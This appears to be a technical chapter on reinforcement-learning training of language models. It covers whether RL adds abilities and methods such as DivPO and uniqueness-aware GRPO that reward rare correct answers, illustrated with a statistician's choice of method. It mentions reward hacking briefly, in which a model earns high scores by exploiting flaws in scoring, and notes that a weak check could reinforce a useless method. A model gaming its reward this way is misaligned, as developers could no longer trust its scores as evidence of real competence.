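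Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 256 answers per math problem to find the ones a model solved rarely or never. For 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, they had a stronger model write worked solutions, used these for SFT, and continued with GRPO. They did this three times, choosing new problems as the model improved. Averaged over five models, this method raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

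So a few dozen demonstrations can be enough to start training, though these came from a stronger model and were followed by a great deal of automatically marked practice. A specialist could write 20 worked analyses using R, but she would need a simulation to mark the practice. She should also include analyses using C, or SFT may teach the model to use R everywhere. The developer should then repeat the test that names the method, using new data, because a model can learn to recommend R fluently without learning to carry it out.

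### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only selects among those it has. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem has a probability p of being correct,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model produces a correct solution in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. With many attempts, it therefore matters little how often the model produces the solution, as long as it can produce it at all.

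In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after verifiable-reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training made existing solutions more probable and lost some rare ones, whereas distillation from a stronger model could add new ones.

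Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B on 120 competition problems and looked at which changes mattered. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of the tokens.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with 4% of tokens replaced |
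|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain in single attempts. The later choices contributed more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. For example, inserting "Wait" at fixed places cut accuracy to 4.5%. A few well-placed choices can evidently change a whole solution, and borrowing them from the trained model preserved more of the base model's variety than training did. As Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't settle the dispute, because the combination differs from both models and its lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be chance.

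Even if reinforcement learning can only select among methods the model can already produce, selection is what the analyst needs when the model seldom chooses R. The limitation matters only for methods the model can't yet produce.

The strongest argument that training creates new abilities concerns combinations of existing skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves steps the model can already solve, which then combine into solutions the base model didn't have. Suppose R takes four steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. All four succeed once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 256 attempts would find a correct solution only 2.5% of the time. If practice raises each step to 90%, all four succeed 66% of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the base model could already produce the solution, though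 too rarely to be practical.

Some experiments support this. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers went on to solve problems whose solutions had structures that had not appeared in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%.

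Other experiments found little or no improvement. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried chained problems. After SFT on examples that included chains of two, reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of up to five, but it produced no improvement without those examples.

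Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the training tasks. *Composition-RL* trained models on combined problems, while *OMEGA* trained them on separate skills and tested them on the combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) fits this explanation. It found that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

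A model that can fit the regression, flip the signs and compute the p-value might therefore learn to combine these steps into R by attempting whole analyses that are scored by simulation. If it hasn't learned why the signs within a school must flip together, the specialist's worked examples would probably help more than her comparisons.

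## Giving extra reward to rare correct methods

A model that can carry out the wild cluster bootstrap (R) may still stop using it during training. Verifiable-reward training usually gives every correct answer the same reward, no matter how many other answers used the same method. Even ideal training then leaves the odds of R against cluster-robust standard errors (C) at 1 to 48.5, and real training can lower them further. Several research groups have therefore added a rarity term to the training signal, which gives a correct answer more weight if few other answers resemble it.

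### How training squeezes out rare answers

Like Yue and colleagues, *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that verifiable-reward training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for larger numbers of attempts.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of this loss to sampling. Training can only reinforce an answer that the model writes, so common answers get more updates. They analyse a simple model that picks one of several outcomes and adjusts its preferences to increase the average reward. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

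p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose that R and C both earn 1 and "something else" earns 0. The average reward is 0.99, so R and C have the same advantage, 0.01. But the formula multiplies C's advantage by 0.97 and R's by 0.02, so C pulls ahead. By the time training has cut the failures from 1% to 0.01%, R has fallen from 2% to about 0.2%, although every answer that used it was correct.

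With a penalty for straying from the reference model, the exact optimum keeps R's original odds against C. Sinha and colleagues leave this penalty out of their formula, so they overstate their result when they call this collapse unavoidable. If every outcome is correct, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change.

Weakening the penalty without rewarding rarity would not change R's odds against C at the optimum. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier attempts to weaken it could raise pass@k, but they often made training unstable and led to lower pass@1 or to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

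### Pairing rare good answers with common poor ones

When developers build preference pairs from a model's own answers, they often take the answer with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed this selection and kept the DPO loss as it was. For each prompt, their method (DivPO) works like this:

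1. Sample many answers and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A setting called rho determines how wide the pools are. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and rho is 30%, the pools contain the answers above 7 and below 3.
3. Take the rarest answer in the top pool as preferred and the most common answer in the bottom pool as rejected.

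Suppose the top answer for the analyst with eight schools is a polished recommendation of C that scores 10, and an answer recommending R scores 7.5. The usual selection would choose the answer recommending C. With rho at 30%, DivPO would choose the one recommending R if it is the rarest in the top pool. With 100 samples, as in one of the experiments, there is an 87% chance that at least one answer recommends R.

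The researchers tried three measures of rarity: the probability the model gives an answer, how often the answer's words occur in the other answers, and another language model's judgment. None of these counts how many sampled answers use the same method, so the "rarest" answer could be an oddly worded recommendation of C. But the procedure works with any measure, including such a count.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Every answer in the correct format earned the same reward, so the researchers paired rare valid answers with common valid ones, and added pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect quality. They measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the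 three attributes.

| Model | Diversity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on fresh samples | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

This is good evidence that preference pairs can weaken a strong default when the alternatives are equally good. But it is also the easiest case, because no name suits the prompt better than another.

On tasks with no automatic check, greater variety came with some loss of quality. The model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model scored the lists. With rho at 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. The researchers then had Llama write full stories from these words. With rho at 10%, the stories had 4% more distinct words than with DPO, at nearly the same score. With rho at 50%, they had 30% more but scored lower than the untrained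 model's stories.

*DIVE* (2025) also selects varied preference examples, and warns that selecting only for variety may pick low-quality outliers. It therefore first discards answers whose meaning is far from that of the others. This is sensible for most purposes, but if 98 of 100 answers recommend C, it might discard the two that recommend R.

### Weighting each success by how many attempts share its method

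Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, measure rarity by method, which is closer to what the analyst needs. Their uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning builds on GRPO. A larger language model reads the group of attempts at a problem and sorts them into clusters that share an overall strategy. (These clusters are sets of attempts, not schools.) For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that apply the quadratic formula belong together even if the algebra differs, while a solution by factoring gets its own cluster. The method then multiplies each attempt's GRPO advantage by

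weight = 1 / (cluster size)^alpha

With alpha at 0, this is ordinary GRPO. With alpha at 1, the weighting has its full effect.

Take a group of eight attempts, of which six are correct and use C, one is correct and uses R, and one is wrong and uses a third method. The average reward is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is 0.331. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.331, or 0.378, and the wrong one has −2.65. Full weighting changes this as follows:

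| Attempts | GRPO advantage of each | Weight | New advantage of each | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct, using C | 0.378 | 1/6 | 0.063 | 0.378 |
| One correct, using R | 0.378 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| One wrong, using a third method | −2.65 | 1 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the six successes with C together contribute six times as much to the update as the single success with R. After the weighting, the two methods contribute equally.

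The weighting can only rescale an existing advantage. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is zero, so R gains nothing. In the running example, if both methods pass the check, R benefits only when a group contains both an answer using R and a failure, which happens in about 1% of groups.

The weight also applies to wrong attempts. If the wrong attempt above had used C, it would have shared a cluster with the six successes, and its advantage would have shrunk from −2.65 to −0.38. A failed attempt at R, alone in its cluster, would keep the full −2.65. So while a model is still learning to carry out R, each failure would push it away from R much more strongly than a failure with C would push it away from C.

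Hu and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, physics and medical cases, with eight attempts per problem. They summarised the results by the area under the pass@k curve, which is roughly the average of pass@k over every k up to a limit. They used the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the mathematical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

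| Test | Highest k | Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| AIME | 256 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Medical cases | 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |

On AIME, ordinary training left the model worse than it started, while training with the weighting produced a better model than either. The gain of 0.044 over ordinary training amounts to fewer than three problems, since two years of AIME contain only 60. On Humanity's Last Exam with k up to 256, the weighting avoided the loss from ordinary training but only tied with the starting model. The medical gains may be noise.

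They also used Qwen3-8B to compare their training recipe with two others meant to preserve variety, DAPO and Forking Token. On Humanity's Last Exam, with k up to 64, the area was 0.217, compared with 0.201 for DAPO and 0.205 for Forking Token. On physics it was 0.365, compared with 0.361 for DAPO and 0.354 for Forking Token.

In a smaller test, the researchers measured the variety of methods directly. They collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems, merged those that shared an idea, and counted how many of the resulting methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five known methods, while the starting model used two. These results are encouraging, but the researchers didn't compare the trained model with one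 trained using ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weighting.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model that sorts the attempts may group them wrongly. They also note that they measure rarity only among the attempts at one problem. A method that the model being trained uses for almost every problem could still count as rare in a particular group of eight attempts.

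### Rescaling the reward so that good answers become equally likely

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, change the reward itself, and with it the distribution that ideal training reaches. By the closed-form optimum, two answers end up equally probable if the gap between their rewards is beta times the gap between their log-probabilities in the reference model. The researchers make this true for all good answers. They choose a reward threshold, take the most probable answer above it as an anchor z, and give every answer y above the threshold the reward

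new reward of y = s(z) + β × [log πref(z) − log πref(y)]

where s(z) is the anchor's original reward. Answers below the threshold keep their old reward.

If each method is treated as a single answer that earns a reward of 1, and beta is 0.1, then C, the anchor, keeps that reward, while R gets 1 + 0.1 × 3.88, or about 1.39. The two are then equally probable at the optimum. With a smaller beta, a smaller bonus would have the same effect.

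The actual formula aims to make all good texts equally probable, but this doesn't necessarily make the methods equally probable. If 1,000 good texts recommended C and ten recommended R, R would get about 1% of the probability. To balance the methods, a developer would have to put estimated method probabilities into the formula.

The rescaling also discards differences in quality above the threshold. Suppose a graded check scores R at 0.95 and C at 0.75 when there are few clusters. With a beta of 0.02, the optimum under ordinary training would be to use R 99.8% of the time. If the threshold were 0.7, both methods would count as good, and the rescaling would reduce R's share to 50%. A threshold of 0.8 would avoid this, but the developer has to know that in advance.

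In the simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the model was more likely to give before training. Many runs with the rescaled reward produced both numbers about equally often, and were correct as reliably as the runs with ordinary training.

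They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, with scores from a reward model. On new prompts, a second reward model scored the answers at 1.32 after GRPO and at 1.45 or 1.60 after the rescaled training, depending on the form of the penalty. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 to 4.14 or 4.62, but a measure of differences in meaning did not improve. With standard errors of about 0.1 on the scores and 0.25 on the counts, only the larger gains are convincing.

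### Dividing the reward by the frequency of the outcome

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling because, in their diagnosis, an outcome's probability multiplies its own updates. The method cancels this effect by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. Training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so an outcome with half the reward of another is half as likely. In practice, the algorithm estimates the probability from the outcome's share of the group, sets a lower limit on the estimate so that no reward becomes enormous, and runs GRPO on the new rewards.

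An outcome here is the final result, regardless of how the model reached it. Factoring and the quadratic formula give the same solutions to a quadratic equation, so the rarer method would receive no extra reward. For the analyst's question, a developer would have to count the recommended method as the outcome.

With that definition, C accounts for six of the eight attempts in the example above, and each of its successes earns 1/0.75, or 1.33. The single success with R earns 8. The table compares the advantages under all the rules that change a GRPO update, with full uniqueness weighting. For the reward rescaling, it uses method probabilities of 97% and 2% and a beta of 0.1.

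| Rule | Each success with C | The success with R | The failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Uniqueness-aware weighting | 0.06 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| Reward rescaling | 0.21 | 1.25 | −2.49 |
| Inverse probability scaling | −0.29 | 2.60 | −0.87 |

Inverse probability scaling gives correct answers that use C a negative advantage, because their reward of 1.33 is below the group's new average of 2. The model learns to use C less, even though C worked every time. This makes sense if the goal is equal shares for each method, but it would be bad for an analyst whose data suit C.

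The method did very well on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has many valid answers and the aim is to find as many as possible. In one task, the model must find all the causal diagrams that fit some experimental results. The table gives the share of valid answers found, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is another method that aims to make the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward.

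| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The result depends on how accurately a group of samples reflects the frequencies. On the causal task, the share found rose from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with groups of 16, but larger groups did no better. If R's true probability is 2%, most groups of eight attempts don't include it, and a group that includes it once gives an estimate of 12.5%, over six times too high.

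Sinha et al. and GX-Chen et al. also tested their methods on drug design. Both started from REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for language models that write molecules as text. The reward combines how strongly a molecule is predicted to bind to its target and how easily chemists could make it. The table gives the average number of different molecules above a reward threshold, first for REINVENT alone and then with the modified reward.

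| Task and threshold | Reward rescaling (five runs) | Inverse probability scaling (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 → 6,834 | 5,695 → 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 → 1,796 | 418 → 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 → 5,635 | 1 → 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 → 1,235 | 0 → 20 |

Reward rescaling increased the yield by 4 to 12%, and some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. It also didn't clearly increase the number of structurally distinct families of molecules. Inverse probability scaling seems far more effective, but its baselines were much weaker. On ALL-AMIDE at the lower threshold, REINVENT alone found 5,433 molecules in the reward rescaling study and only one in the inverse probability scaling study. The settings must have differed, so we can't rank the two methods from these results.

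### Variety and appropriate choice

A chemist who can test hundreds of molecules benefits from a model that proposes many good ones, but the analyst with eight schools will run only one test, so she needs the model to recommend the right method first. Gains in pass@k are weak evidence that it will. If R's probability rises from 2% to 5%, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 answers goes from 73% to 96%, but 95% of individual answers still recommend something else.

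These experiments also use competition problems, for which any correct method is appropriate. A geometry proof by trigonometry is as good as one by similar triangles if both reach the right answer. The experiments therefore show that training can preserve several methods, but not whether the model learns which one suits a given case.

A rarity term alone gives the model no reason to learn this. Analysts rarely use R, whether they have eight schools or eight hundred, so R gets the bonus in both cases as long as it passes the check. Training could therefore make R more likely on every prompt, including the many that suit C. Once the model usually proposes R for eight schools, C becomes the rare method there, and any answer using C that passes the check gets the bonus.

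Such passes would be frequent if the program simulated only one data set without an effect and rewarded any method that found none. At the error rates that MacKinnon and colleagues measured with nine regions, C would pass about 91 to 93% of the time and R about 93 to 95%. A method that never reports an effect is useless but would always pass. If the model seldom proposed it, full uniqueness weighting would reinforce it six times as strongly as each success in a cluster of six. A better check would run each proposed method on about 1,000 data sets, enough to tell an error rate of 9% from one of 5%. It would also include data with a real effect to test whether the method finds it.

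With a check that good, the rarity term may be unnecessary for the analyst, and it weakens the penalty for the common method when that method is wrong. Suppose seven of eight attempts use C and fail, and one uses R and passes. Ordinary GRPO gives the R attempt an advantage of 2.65 and each C attempt an advantage of −0.38. Full uniqueness weighting leaves R's advantage unchanged but divides each penalty for C by seven, so the total penalty for C shrinks from −2.65 to −0.38.

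An artificial bonus for variety can also displace a common answer that was right. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training models to give varied answers, includes an example in which the user asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. After the training, its six answers included that book and *The Great Gatsby*, but also *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly. The answers became more varied, but *The Night Fire* fits the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

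### Rewarding rarity without an automatic check

For many questions, no program can check whether an answer is right, so a reward model or a person has to set the standard. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a reward model to set a quality threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of five answers from the untrained model. During training, the model writes six answers to each prompt, each under a different numbered role. An answer earns a bonus for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if its score reaches the threshold.

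When the researchers rewarded only variety, without the gate, the model's answers were the most varied of all, but its accuracy on general tests was the lowest, and it collapsed when the model answered under the numbered roles. With the gate, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% when it answered without a role or a reasoning phase, compared with 66.2% for DivPO. On open-ended prompts, the average difference in meaning between answers, on the researchers' scale, rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. But when the model had to propose new research papers, variety hardly changed and quality fell slightly.

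A gate like this depends on the accuracy of its scorer. If the reward model gives familiar text higher scores, an answer recommending R may fall below the threshold and earn no bonus, even if it is rare and correct. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists remedies for some known faults of AI judges. These include using a judge from a different model family, adjusting for length and changing the order of the answers, but none of them supplies the statistical knowledge needed to identify R as right for eight schools.

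The model gives a varied answer when the prompt includes a numbered role, and its standard answer otherwise. This separation is useful because an analyst could use the roles to see several methods, while the default answer can use whichever method fits best. Training that default would still require judgements about which method fits.

Sorting sampled answers by method, as Hu and colleagues do, could save a specialist work, because she would need to judge only one answer from each cluster. She should be asked which method she would choose for this study. If she were asked only whether each answer is acceptable, she would probably accept both R and C for eight hundred schools, and favouring the rarest acceptable answer would then teach the model to recommend R there too.
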